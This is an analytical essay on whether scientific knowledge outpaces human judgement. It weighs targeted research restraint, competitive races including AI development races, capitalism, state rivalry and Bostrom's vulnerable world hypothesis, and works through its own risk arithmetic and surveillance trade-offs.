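Persson and Savulescu offer the fullest defence of the claim that judgement improves too slowly. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human moral psychology evolved in small groups with simple tools. People therefore care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel little responsibility for harm they do jointly with millions of others. Great harm is also far easier to do than equally great good. For example, a driver could kill a dozen people on any day but will probably never get the chance to save a dozen.

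Their main remedy is moral enhancement, through education and perhaps one day through drugs or genetic methods. In an earlier paper, they argued that the faster growth of knowledge was a reason not to enhance people's intelligence unless their morals also improved. Bostrom's analysis suggests that better morals would help less than one might hope. Suppose a new technology lets an ordinary person kill a million others, and nobody knows how many murderous people it would take to devastate civilisation with it. If the number needed could lie anywhere across three to six orders of magnitude, with each order equally likely, halving the number of murderous people would change the outcome in only about 5 to 10% of cases (log₁₀ 2 is 0.3, divided by 6 or by 3), the same range Bostrom gives. He is more hopeful about weapons that only a few governments can build, because changing the attitudes of even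 a few of them could make a great difference.

There is little direct evidence about human judgement. Jake (2018) posted a nearly identical essay, *The Knowledge Explosion*, on a philosophy forum. When a reader asked him for studies showing that adults cannot manage the power they have, he replied that he was not the person to supply them. He also noted that Europeans fought each other for centuries and that most of them stopped after the pain of the Second World War, which is close to a counterexample. Perhaps people improve quickly after a disaster, but that would not help if the disaster ended civilisation.

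### The arithmetic of repeated risk

A stockpile of weapons is a state risk, meaning that the risk accumulates with each year the stockpile exists. Suppose, for illustration, that each of *n* dangerous technologies independently has a yearly chance *p* of 0.2% of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in *T* years is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*nT*).

| Technologies | Yearly chance for each | Chance of catastrophe in a century |
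|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.2% | 45% |
| 6 | 0.2% | 70% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 45% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 26% |

Advocates of restraint have in mind that going from three technologies to six raises the risk from 45% to 70%. Halving the yearly chance for each of the six would also bring the risk back to 45%. For small chances, the result depends almost entirely on *n* multiplied by *p*, so the formula gives no reason to prefer fewer technologies to better management. A planner has to ask which is cheaper and more likely to work.

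The assumption of independence matters a great deal. If a war between great powers, or some other single event, would set off all three technologies at once, and nothing else would set off any of them, then the risk over the century is 18%, the same as for one technology. Giving up one of the three would then not reduce the risk at all, but preventing the war would eliminate it.

Tanny also overstates what survival requires when he says that people must manage these powers perfectly, every day, forever. Suppose the yearly chance of catastrophe starts at 0.2% and falls by a fiftieth each year as people learn. The yearly chances add up to 10% over all future time (0.2% divided by 0.02), which gives the technology about a 9.5% chance of ever causing a catastrophe. That is a bad risk, but it means that people who keep improving can probably avoid catastrophe indefinitely without being perfect.

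This no longer holds when new dangerous technologies keep arriving. If ten arrive, each starting at 0.2%, the chance that at least one ever causes a catastrophe is 63%, and it approaches certainty if they never stop arriving. The case for restraint therefore depends mainly on how fast new dangers appear compared with how fast people get better at handling unfamiliar ones. How long the old dangers last matters less than Tanny suggests.

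### What one laboratory can do

Restraint has to be collective because of the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Sandberg described in a 2016 paper. In the earlier example, ten well-meaning laboratories each have a 5% chance of error, so there is a 40% chance that at least one wrongly releases a hazardous result. If one laboratory becomes so careful that it never releases anything hazardous, the other nine still produce a 37% chance of release. The careful laboratory's director has given up publications, perhaps including useful ones, to reduce the risk by about three percentage points.

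A shared norm greatly reduces the risk of a dangerous release. Suppose all ten laboratories agree not to release a worrying result until at least one other laboratory has independently judged it safe. A dangerous result then gets out only if at least two laboratories make the same mistake, which has an 8.6% chance of happening. But if every laboratory had to approve, and each recognised a harmless result as harmless 95% of the time, at least one would mistakenly veto a harmless result 40% of the time. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should defer somewhat to the group's judgement even without a formal rule.

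These figures depend on the laboratories making their mistakes independently. Scientists who have read the same papers and trained under the same people may well share a blind spot, in which case a second opinion adds little. Consultation is also risky, as Bostrom shows with his imaginary Szilard. Few colleagues will stop publishing unless Szilard explains the danger, but explaining it spreads the idea. The best rule probably needs only a few trusted reviewers.

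The curse concerns honest mistakes, not cases where a laboratory or government understands the danger and goes ahead because it expects others to. In the debate under Jake's essay, a participant called ChatteringMonkey described this as a kind of prisoner's dilemma. A country that abstains while others continue still faces the danger and forgoes the benefits. Advice to defer to colleagues won't solve this, because each country's best move is to continue regardless of what the others do. Abstaining has to become safe, which requires a way to check that rivals are abstaining too.

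Joy saw that his proposal would need verification. Nuclear technology had been fairly easy to verify, he wrote, because its military and commercial uses were reasonably separable and instruments could detect radioactivity. The uses of genetics, nanotechnology and robotics are harder to separate. Inspectors would need access to companies on an unprecedented scale, both online and at physical sites, which would conflict with trade secrecy and personal privacy. Joy also wanted scientists to adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations even at high personal risk. His version of knowledge restraint therefore also requires a large programme of institutional governance. He blamed global capitalism and its competitive pressures for much of the haste in developing these technologies.

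### Knowledge in general or some knowledge

Forum readers raised an objection that applies more to Tanny's wording than to Joy's. The examples are all technologies, mostly weapons, but the conclusion is about knowledge in general. A philosopher posting as Doug told Jake that learning another digit of pi, or more about the oceans, does not seem to endanger anyone. Jake answered that mathematics helps make nuclear weapons possible. That is true, but mathematics also contributes to vaccines and weather forecasts, and anyone who refused every discovery that might contribute to a weapon would have to refuse nearly all of them.

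ChatteringMonkey argued that a narrower claim, that only some knowledge is dangerous, would hardly be controversial, since funding agencies already have ethics boards. If governments overrule those boards, ChatteringMonkey added, they do so because they value power and economic growth more than safety, and a better philosophy of knowledge would not change that. Jake agreed that some knowledge is more dangerous than the rest and said he only opposed pushing forward on all fronts as fast as possible. Two years later, Hippyhead (2020), in *Is Science A Death Trap?*, compared humanity to a driver whose car keeps accelerating while his skill hardly improves. ChatteringMonkey again answered that competing countries and companies are pressing the accelerator.

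Hippyhead replied that international agreements need a public that understands why the compromises are necessary. This seems a fair defence of the essays. They are a weak guide to which research to stop, but a government is unlikely to agree to give up a valuable technology if its voters believe that more knowledge is always better.

Jake also claimed, more boldly, that it doesn't matter if the benefits of knowledge outweigh the harms by a thousand to one, because the collapse of civilisation would erase all the benefits. Unless the argument takes into account how likely collapse is, it would forbid any research with the slightest chance of ending in disaster, and would also forbid abandoning any research that might avert one. Doug later pointed out that people need more knowledge to deal with climate change. The argument works only where research raises the total risk of collapse, so somebody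 still has to estimate both the risk of doing the research and the risk of not doing it.

### Freedom of inquiry and who decides

Sinsheimer was more careful about this than his reputation as an advocate of forbidden knowledge suggests. He preferred to call such knowledge "inopportune". Sinsheimer (1978), in *The Presumptions of Science*, compared science to a developing organism, which must express the information in its genes in an orderly pattern or suffer disaster, and asked whether people must acquire knowledge in a measured order too. Two years earlier, Sinsheimer, in *An Inquiry Into Inquiry*, had written that restraint could mean "guidance and pacing, not eternal prohibition". He thought the ability to predict harm should stay in proportion to the ability to prevent it, and asked what use it was to forecast an earthquake if people could do little to spare themselves the consequences.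 (They could at least leave town.)

He distinguished several reasons for limiting inquiry. Most scientists already accepted limits on methods that violate human dignity, and many accepted limits on experiments that endanger bystanders. Cost can also rule out a project. The controversial reason was that people might be better off not knowing the answer.

The microbiologist Bernard Davis objected to restricting basic knowledge. In *Fear of Progress in Biology*, Davis (1986) accepted restrictions on dangerous procedures and noted that nobody resists the licensing of laboratories that use radioactive materials. But he argued that people cannot foresee all the good and bad consequences of any basic knowledge, so society should control the applications that prove harmful and leave the knowledge alone. He admitted that nuclear energy might be a case where the peril outweighs the promise, then asked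 how anyone could have arranged for physics to stop short of it.

Sinsheimer had already answered the proposal to control only applications. He called it "very largely a cop-out" for scientists to leave the use of their discoveries to society. In a free-enterprise economy, he wrote, people will usually adopt anything that gives pleasure, yields a profit or seems to strengthen national defence. He added that nobody might like a society with enough control to prevent this, and that science might not thrive in it.

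Sinsheimer has the stronger argument where the first harmful application could leave no chance to learn from it. Davis wanted to wait for demonstrable harm, and he accepted that society must continue to rely largely on trial and error. He also recognised that errors might now do far more harm than before, and thought the problem was whether people could develop effective corrections quickly enough. They probably can for most biology, but an engineered pandemic might not leave enough time.

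If some research should not go ahead, somebody has to decide which. Davis preferred committees of scientists who know the field, because their judgement is better informed and because pure science has a tradition of open publication and mutual scrutiny that business and politics lack. Hippyhead distrusted them because scientists owe their salaries and status to producing more knowledge. Both have a point. A mixed body would probably do better than either scientists or laymen alone, and its members would be less likely to share the same blind spot.

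In *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, the philosopher Kitcher describes a modest criticism of the ideal of pure science, namely that people always rely on value judgements when they choose what to study. If so, value judgements already shape science before anyone restrains it. Kitcher thinks research priorities should ideally match what well-informed citizens would agree on after deliberating together. But he doubts that an official ban is the way to stop harmful research, because people may take it as proof that the authorities are hiding an unwelcome truth.

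The Nobel laureate Baltimore (1978) wrote in *Limiting science*, published in the same issue of *Dædalus* as Sinsheimer's 1978 essay, that molecular biologists had set their own priorities with virtually no restraints. Researchers do restrain themselves informally, however. Kempner, Merz and Bosk (2011), in *Forbidden Knowledge*, interviewed 41 academics and concluded that scientists create forbidden knowledge through their everyday practices, in which stories of past controversies play a part. Such restraint is hard to challenge because no committee has made a decision that anyone could appeal, whereas a formal rule would at least have an author and a stated reason.

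### The record of suppression

People in authority have often wrongly suppressed knowledge. Sinsheimer raised this objection to his own argument, writing that history "from the Inquisition to Lysenko" suggests that people would probably abuse power over inquiry. The Inquisition put Galileo under house arrest for defending the view that the Earth moves. Trofim Lysenko, a Soviet agronomist, persuaded the government to outlaw genetics in 1948, which set back Soviet biology for a generation.

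Defenders of restraint can reply that the authorities in these cases were protecting a doctrine, and that nobody had a credible account of how astronomy or genetics would kill millions. A requirement to name the physical harm would have ruled out both restrictions. They can also point to Fermi's carbon measurement, where secrecy may have done some good. Their best reply is that wrongly suppressing knowledge is easier to correct than wrongly publishing it. Soviet biologists eventually went back to genetics, but nobody can take back published instructions for making a weapon.

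Mistaken suppression can do lasting harm even if the research later resumes, because people may die of a disease during the delay. A requirement to name the harm works only if people name real harms. Brown and Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected a nuclear apocalypse. Neither has happened, although the apocalypse remains possible.

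Sinsheimer's 1976 essay named four lines of research that he expected to do more harm than good, though he conceded that they might be "personal crotchets". The list allows a small test of his judgment. The first item was cheaper and simpler isotope separation, which he thought would make power slightly cheaper and bombs far easier to build. That concern has held up very well, and Bostrom gave the same reason for discouraging the laser version 43 years later. The second was a simple method of choosing a child's sex. Sinsheimer was right about the harm, since selection in favour of boys did unbalance the sex ratio in China and India. But parents mostly relied on ultrasound scans, which doctors had adopted for other purposes, so refusing to fund research on sex selection would have prevented little. The third was indiscriminate research on ageing, which is much harder to condemn now that so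 many people live long enough to develop dementia. The last was trying to contact extraterrestrial intelligence, and nobody yet knows whether that would do more harm than good. Of the four, only isotope separation makes a clear case for restraint, and only it has an obvious physical route to mass killing.

### Targeted restraint or a general slowdown

Bostrom considers a general halt to technological development unworkable because it would require people to stop inventing things almost everywhere, and because the permanent stagnation that followed would itself be an existential catastrophe. Critics of Joy thought even his narrower proposal unrealistic. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, held that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and oversight. The futurist Max More, in *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future*, called global relinquishment obviously unrealistic.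 Joy's proposal was easy to criticize because he named three whole fields without saying which parts of them people should give up.

A slowdown is milder than a halt, so Bostrom's objection does not rule it out. Its value depends on what makes people better at handling danger. Judgement might improve with time alone. If the chance of catastrophe from any new technology fell by a fiftieth each year, whether or not anyone had built it, a technology delayed by 34 years would carry half the risk. But if people learn mainly from experience with the technology, the delay does not make them any better prepared. And if they learn from research, as Davis hoped they would from studying the biology of human behaviour, a general slowdown delays that learning as well as the dangerous technology. It also delays defences. None of its advocates has shown that judgement improves with time alone, and without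 that the case for a general slowdown is weak.

Targeted restraint makes sense in a fairly narrow set of cases, where people can describe in advance how a discovery could lead to mass death, the benefits are small or available by other means, and few laboratories can do the work. Isotope separation meets these conditions. The biologist Kevin Esvelt makes a similar case against identifying viruses that could cause pandemics. Proposals to ban some AI research, by contrast, concern work that is much more profitable and much harder to separate from useful work.

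Even well-chosen restraint mostly just delays the spread of dangerous knowledge. Bostrom calls censorship a stopgap at best, but he thinks that for several years only specialists in a certain type of laboratory might be able to use a new biological weapon. Screening the people who work there more closely could reduce the danger during those years and give governments time to prepare for wider access.

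Targeted restraint does not cover discoveries whose danger nobody can foresee, although premises as broad as Tanny's would apply to those too. In 1932, a funder looking for dangerous physics would have had no reason to single out the work that led to fission. Restraint on such discoveries can begin only when somebody notices the danger, and it is more likely to work if laboratories have already agreed whom to consult before they publish.

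## The case for governing competition, capitalism and rivalry

Some dangerous discoveries will get past any system of restraint, and advocates of institutional governance focus mainly on what people do with them afterwards. They argue that how much harm knowledge does depends on who holds it and what brings those people profit, power or safety. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed how to make ammonia from the nitrogen in the air. Much of the world now eats food grown with fertiliser made from this ammonia. But during the First World War, Germany could no longer import nitrates, so its factories used ammonia to make explosives.

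Reformers disagree about whether to blame competition, capitalism or rivalry between states. Each diagnosis has its own evidence and leads to its own remedy.

### Competition and the race to be first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* to show that competition alone can make careful people careless. They had AI in mind but thought the model also fitted other technologies where being first brings a large advantage.

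Several teams compete to build something. Each has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. At *e* = 0 the teams don't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 they think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

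Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the follower must reduce its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of about *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. The leader can therefore raise its safety only until the two payoffs are equal, at *s* = Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. With full enmity and a lead of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4 and has a 60% chance of causing a disaster. Halving the enmity raises its safety to 0.8 and reduces the chance of disaster to 20%. The more capable team wins in both cases, and it takes the extra risk only to deter the follower from overtaking.

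Now suppose that neither team knows even its own capability, so each expects to win half the time. If a team cuts safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *s* × *e* to it. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the half of cases the team would have won anyway. These effects balance at *s* = µ/(2*e*). If µ is 2 and enmity is complete, both teams choose complete safety.

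The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Lower enmity reduces the risk, and more teams usually increase it. But adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. With µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than one.

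*Racing to the Precipice* finds, surprisingly, that a race is safest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are. A team that learns it is weak takes risks to compensate, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. The paper is purely theoretical, but its claim about weak teams now has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) used human participants and found that falling behind drove unsafe development.

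Parties to an agreement need to know whether the others are keeping it. The teams in the model choose once and cannot make agreements, so information only helps them work out how much risk to take. The model therefore does not justify governments keeping laboratories ignorant about each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make a slower pace harder to sustain. Armstrong and colleagues also acknowledge that secrecy can get in the way of trust. Inspection thus seems valuable as part of a pact, but might make matters worse without one.

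Modellers disagree about whether danger can stop a race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, players keep racing forever if the risk is low but not if it is high. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), they race however large the catastrophe is. A shared disaster may not deter a player who expects to suffer it whichever side causes it. If that is the usual situation, better evidence of danger will not end a race, and governments would have to change the prize or enforce an agreement. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racers misjudge their own interests, because racing makes opponents more likely to race and winning may be worth less than they think. If so, persuasion could replace some enforcement. Models alone cannot settle this, because the answer depends on payoffs that the modellers chose.

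The remedies for competition are fairly modest. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams, sharing discoveries, building trust and favouring lines of research in which skipping precautions brings little advantage. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers having firms promise to share extraordinary profits, which would make losing less painful. It also notes that in the original model a disaster hurts every firm equally. If an accident mainly hurt the firm that caused it, rivals would have less reason to overtake a careless leader.

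### Capitalism and who steers technology

Luke Kemp, who studies catastrophic risk at the University of Cambridge, argues in "Agents of Doom" (BBC Future, 2021) that talk of humanity endangering itself hides how few organisations are responsible, chiefly military-industrial complexes, fossil fuel companies and large technology firms. They gain money or power from dangerous activities while other people bear most of the harm, and they are rich enough to resist control. A widely cited count traces about 70% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988 to a hundred fossil fuel producers. Most of those emissions came from customers burning the fuel, so the figure is more useful for identifying where regulators could act than for assigning blame.

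In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), Kemp traces the problem to hierarchies much older than capitalism, which were based on domination and whose rulers competed for status and resources. He proposes democratic control, including citizens' assemblies and juries, and a limit on personal wealth. He thinks a jury of ordinary citizens would not have let fossil fuel companies hide what they knew about climate change.

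In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson explain how owners come to steer technology. They argue that engineers can develop a technology in many directions, and that powerful people choose the direction to suit their own interests and vision, then persuade everyone else that it is simply progress. In the first decades of Britain's industrial revolution, factories produced far more per worker, but real wages hardly rose and hours grew longer. Workers gained much more later, once new industries needed their labour and they had unions and the vote. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore want stronger organisations to counter the owners. They also recommend breaking up the largest technology firms, ending tax rules that favour machines over employees, and subsidising technologies that make workers more useful.

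Their subject is prosperity, and extending their argument to catastrophe requires some care. Mill owners lost nothing when their workers' wages stood still, but an owner today would be as likely as anyone to die in an engineered pandemic. This gives owners some reason for caution, but too little, because an owner who considers only his own life and profits ignores the risk to eight billion other people.

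The obvious objection to blaming capitalism is that the Soviet Union abolished private ownership and still built nuclear and biological weapons. It tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. Spies helped, but Bostrom accepts the historian David Holloway's judgement that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. It later secretly developed biological weapons that it had promised by treaty to give up.

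This objection is less damaging to Kemp, whose account includes the armed forces of any state, or to Acemoglu and Johnson, who worry about power that nobody can check. Their worry applies to Soviet officials, who faced no independent unions, courts or newspapers. But if unaccountable power is the problem, the remedy is to make it accountable, and nationalising firms might make it less so. Capitalism is a good explanation for dangerous products whose harm falls on people who neither sell nor buy them, but a poor one for nuclear warheads.

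Democratic control also requires citizens who want it and think it possible. Dotson (2015) treats doubt about whether it is desirable or feasible as itself a barrier, and argues that the habit of leaving technology to experts probably has practical and material roots. Voters may also want the dangerous technology, especially when they fear another country.

### Rivalry between states

That fear can produce an arms race even when nobody wants a war. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in 1950. When a state arms to protect itself, neighbours unsure of its intentions arm in response, which leaves everyone less safe. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when defensive weapons look the same as offensive ones.

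Missile silos illustrate the security dilemma. Bostrom explains that enough hardened silos could assure a country that some of its missiles would survive an attack. But an arsenal that large might also be able to destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, so each side's protection threatens the other. Submarines were better because strategists on both sides thought them nearly impossible to find and destroy all at once, which left neither side much to gain from striking first. States can therefore ease the security dilemma by choosing less threatening weapons, without any change of government or economic system. The severity of the dilemma also depends on trust. Bostrom remarks that a technology that rewarded striking first would be much less alarming if the states concerned felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

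The political scientist Allan Dafoe argues more broadly that people can shape a technology a great deal in the short run and on a small scale, but that over long periods, military and economic competition selects technologies that make societies powerful. A society that refuses such a technology may have to adopt it later, or a rival that has adopted it may dominate or absorb that society. Japan, for example, let its firearms stagnate for two centuries under the Tokugawa shoguns, who faced no serious foreign threat, but rearmed quickly after American warships arrived in 1853.

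If Dafoe is right, one country's restraint will not last while its rivals continue. His argument is also a problem for reformers, because competition can eliminate institutions. A state that gives up military strength to make itself safer may lose to one that does not, and its better rules would then disappear too.

Some evidence supports this mechanism. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, studied two centuries of technology adoption and found that countries adopted new technologies faster when power was spread among more states. They attribute this to leaders' fear of attack or coercion. The finding is encouraging for reformers because it means the pressure to adopt varies with political conditions. But reducing that pressure would probably slow the adoption of useful technologies too.

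Selection is also less exact than Dafoe's argument might suggest. *No True Scotland* collects cases of premodern societies whose technologies diverged in surprising ways. It suggests that more paths are viable than people assume, though it acknowledges that these cases may not tell us much about the modern world. States also choose badly. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* attributes some of the American armed forces' enthusiasm for new weapons to competition between the services and to programme managers who exaggerate to get money. Some dangerous weapons may exist mainly because officials wanted funding, and a government can correct that without waiting for its rivals.

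### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom is less interested in which institution is to blame than in what would protect people from any discovery at all. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. That condition has three features:

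- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- No authority can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People and governments have a wide variety of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation here means an event at least as bad as 15% of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true. Even if it is, disaster is not certain, because the world might change in time to prevent it.

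Bostrom compares inventions to balls in an urn and calls a technology that destroys civilisation by default a black ball. He describes four ways a technology could be one.

| Type | Example | How the damage happens | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few malicious people use them | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Nuclear weapons that reward striking first | A few powerful states have reason to attack | Global governance |
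| 2b | Much more severe global warming | Millions of people each do a little harm for personal gain | Global governance and ordinary law enforcement |
| 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the Earth | Everyone thinks the technology is worth using and is wrong | More caution and better risk assessment |

Accidents and rivalry are hard to separate. Bostrom imagines that the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and needed ten more years of study to be sure. The project's leaders would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but an enforceable agreement with Germany was impossible. Fearing that Hitler would not stop for a 1% risk, they might have gone ahead. In that case, knowing more about the danger would not have been enough to prevent it.

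Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise a vulnerable world: restricting technological development, changing the distribution of human motives, and establishing either extremely effective preventive policing or effective global governance. He reaches his conclusion by elimination. He has already ruled out a complete halt to invention, and targeted restrictions cover only foreseeable dangers.

Changing motives does not work well either when the harm comes from many small acts. Suppose a damaging technology saves each user part of a year's income, and civilisation fails if half the world uses it. Bostrom guesses that a saving of less than 1% might be enough to tempt half of humanity. If people became more altruistic, so that tempting half of them took a saving of 2%, this would help only with technologies whose savings fell between the two figures.

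That leaves policing and global governance. Bostrom thinks that either could stabilise some vulnerabilities alone but that others require both, so a general solution needs both. A state that monitors all its citizens can still start a nuclear war, and better control at home may even make it more dangerous abroad, since the bloodiest wars have relied on states that were good at taxation, conscription and propaganda. A treaty between governments, meanwhile, does not stop an individual from using a pathogen to kill people. If a single release could kill billions, one country that refused to police its laboratories would endanger everyone, so some authority would have to compel it. Bostrom thinks policing and global governance together would stabilise most vulnerabilities and make it safe to continue scientific progress.

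Bostrom wants general protection, including against discoveries that nobody has yet imagined. More limited measures may be enough for a known danger. For example, a government that knows which material a weapon requires can control that material. His argument therefore supports some system that could respond to surprises much more strongly than it supports universal surveillance.

### Individuals, insiders and governments

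Some technologies need only one malicious user to cause a catastrophe, and better incentives for states and firms will not stop that person. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million, or over 8,000 people worldwide, would cause mass destruction if they could and cannot be deterred. If any of them could easily kill millions, ending capitalism and war would not be enough to prevent it.

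How serious this objection is depends on how hard the weapon is to make and use. Anders Sandberg and the biosecurity researcher Cassidy Nelson examined this in "Who Should We Fear More: Biohackers, Disgruntled Postdocs, or Bad Governments?" (2020). In their model, an attacker must complete a chain of independent steps to release a pathogen. There are many weak actors and very few powerful ones, but more powerful actors are more likely to complete each step.

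A simplified version, with invented numbers, shows why the length of the chain matters. Suppose 10,000 amateurs, 500 laboratory insiders and 10 governments want to carry out an attack. An amateur completes each step with a probability of 10%, an insider with 50% and a government with 95%. For a chain of *N* steps, the expected number of successes in a group is the number of actors multiplied by that probability raised to the power *N*. Their shares of the total are:

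| Steps in the chain | Amateurs | Insiders | Governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Almost 0% | 23% | 77% |
| 5 | Less than 1% | 67% | 33% |
| 2 | 43% | 53% | 4% |
| 1 | 79% | 20% | 1% |

Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that a powerful actor would be the most likely culprit when the chain has many steps, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely culprits. When some steps are harder than others, the hardest step mostly determines who succeeds.

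This supports institutional governance as long as biological weapons remain difficult, because the main danger then comes from states and from people inside well-equipped laboratories. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* argues that they are more difficult than many experts assume, and treats the claim that amateur biologists could supply bioterrorists with useful tools and knowledge as a myth. But tools can improve, and publishing a method that removes the hardest step would weaken this case. Withholding that method, or controlling a material it requires, would do more good than a general effort to make people less hostile. But the model does not measure intentions. A government may be very capable of releasing a pandemic and have no wish to start one that would also kill its own people.

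### Criticisms of the vulnerable world hypothesis

The economist Robin Hanson, in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, objected that Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government without looking equally hard for new dangers. Bostrom says that he leaves out nearly all the disadvantages because they are well known, and that he is not recommending surveillance or world government all things considered. This answers the charge of bias fairly well, but it also means that readers cannot judge from his paper alone whether either is a good idea.

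Hanson also doubted the claim, then common among people in technology, that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. He had seen no series of data showing this for guns, bombs, germs or computer hacking. He quoted the writer Kevin Kelly, who held in 2012 that a person working alone could kill no more people than one living 2,000 years earlier. Sandberg had also looked for a trend and found no strong one. Measured by lethality per dollar, he reported, an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equal, and the heavier weapons need large teams to support them. (One of Hanson's readers replied that thieves do not pay development costs.)

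The lack of a trend is good evidence that destruction is not steadily becoming easier, but weaker evidence about a sudden discovery. Nobody would have predicted the atomic bomb from a chart of explosives up to 1938, and a pathogen that spreads by itself does not need a large support team after its release.

Hanson worried more broadly that extreme cases make bad law. A planner who uses unlikely disasters to justify stronger government should also consider the unlikely disasters it could cause, and may find the two very hard to compare. He thought governments had responded badly to extreme scenarios about nanotechnology, so he would rather improve governance than simply increase its power.

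In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes an alternative, the friendly world hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even without much stronger government. Nielsen assumed something like this for most of his life but now takes the vulnerable world hypothesis seriously. He notes that whether a recipe for disaster exists depends on circumstances as well as the laws of nature. For example, whether a molecule causes a pandemic depends partly on people's immune systems. This suggests making people harder to harm, a response that Bostrom's emphasis on policing can obscure.

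In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković objects to treating invention as a blind draw from an urn. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones in steps they can explain, so he thinks researchers could map the possible technologies in advance and locate the dangerous ones. Governments could then direct research instead of waiting to police its results. This seems feasible for technologies close to existing ones, but much less feasible for those that depend on an unexpected discovery like fission. A good map would also be an information hazard, because it would show malicious readers where to look for dangerous technologies.

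David Manheim's "fragile world hypothesis" (2020) describes a different danger. He argues that technological progress may make societies so complex and interdependent that a combination of ordinary failures could bring them down. Police would have nobody to arrest for such a collapse, so spare capacity and simpler systems would probably help more than surveillance or a world authority.

### The danger of a lasting tyranny

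To show what preventive policing might require, Bostrom imagines that everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. A government that ran such a system could find its opponents before they organised. If it also governed the world, they would have no foreign country to escape to, and people would have no rival system to compare it with.

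Surveillance could offer a lot of protection, but it could also do great harm. If it halved a yearly catastrophe risk of 0.2%, the total risk over a century would fall from 18% to just under 10%. If a lasting tyranny were as bad as a catastrophe, surveillance would be worth having only if it added less than about nine percentage points to the risk of tyranny. Nobody has a reliable estimate of that risk, but several twentieth-century governments became totalitarian with much cruder tools.

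Bostrom replies that engineers might design the system so that several independent parties must consent before anyone can use it, and so that each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision. Nielsen sketches a similar idea, which he calls provably beneficial surveillance. Bostrom also argues that a careful system built in calm times might prevent a worse one that a frightened government would build after an attack. That is possible, but it assumes that the government would not abandon the safeguards after that attack. He accepts that his hypothesis would allow one dominant superpower to provide the necessary protection by force, so the hypothesis requires little of a world authority beyond preventing disaster.

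Surveillance might also create some of the people it is meant to catch. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the small group who would destroy civilisation. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel can't show how often this happens. But if oppression turns even a few victims into mass murderers, a surveillance system that misses one attacker in a thousand could lose much of its benefit, and limiting totalitarian movements would also be a safety measure.

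### Whether reform would come in time

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a particular danger appears and still build stronger institutions in time. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that a nuclear war could destroy them, and scrapping most of their weapons might have saved more than ten trillion dollars, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. Governments need time to explain why an agreement is necessary, negotiate it and set up bodies to enforce it. By the time one reluctant country joins, another may have changed its mind.

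A biological discovery might leave only hours or days to respond, so Bostrom suggests that states could build a surveillance system before it is needed and keep it mostly unused. He acknowledges that any future tyrant could then switch it on.

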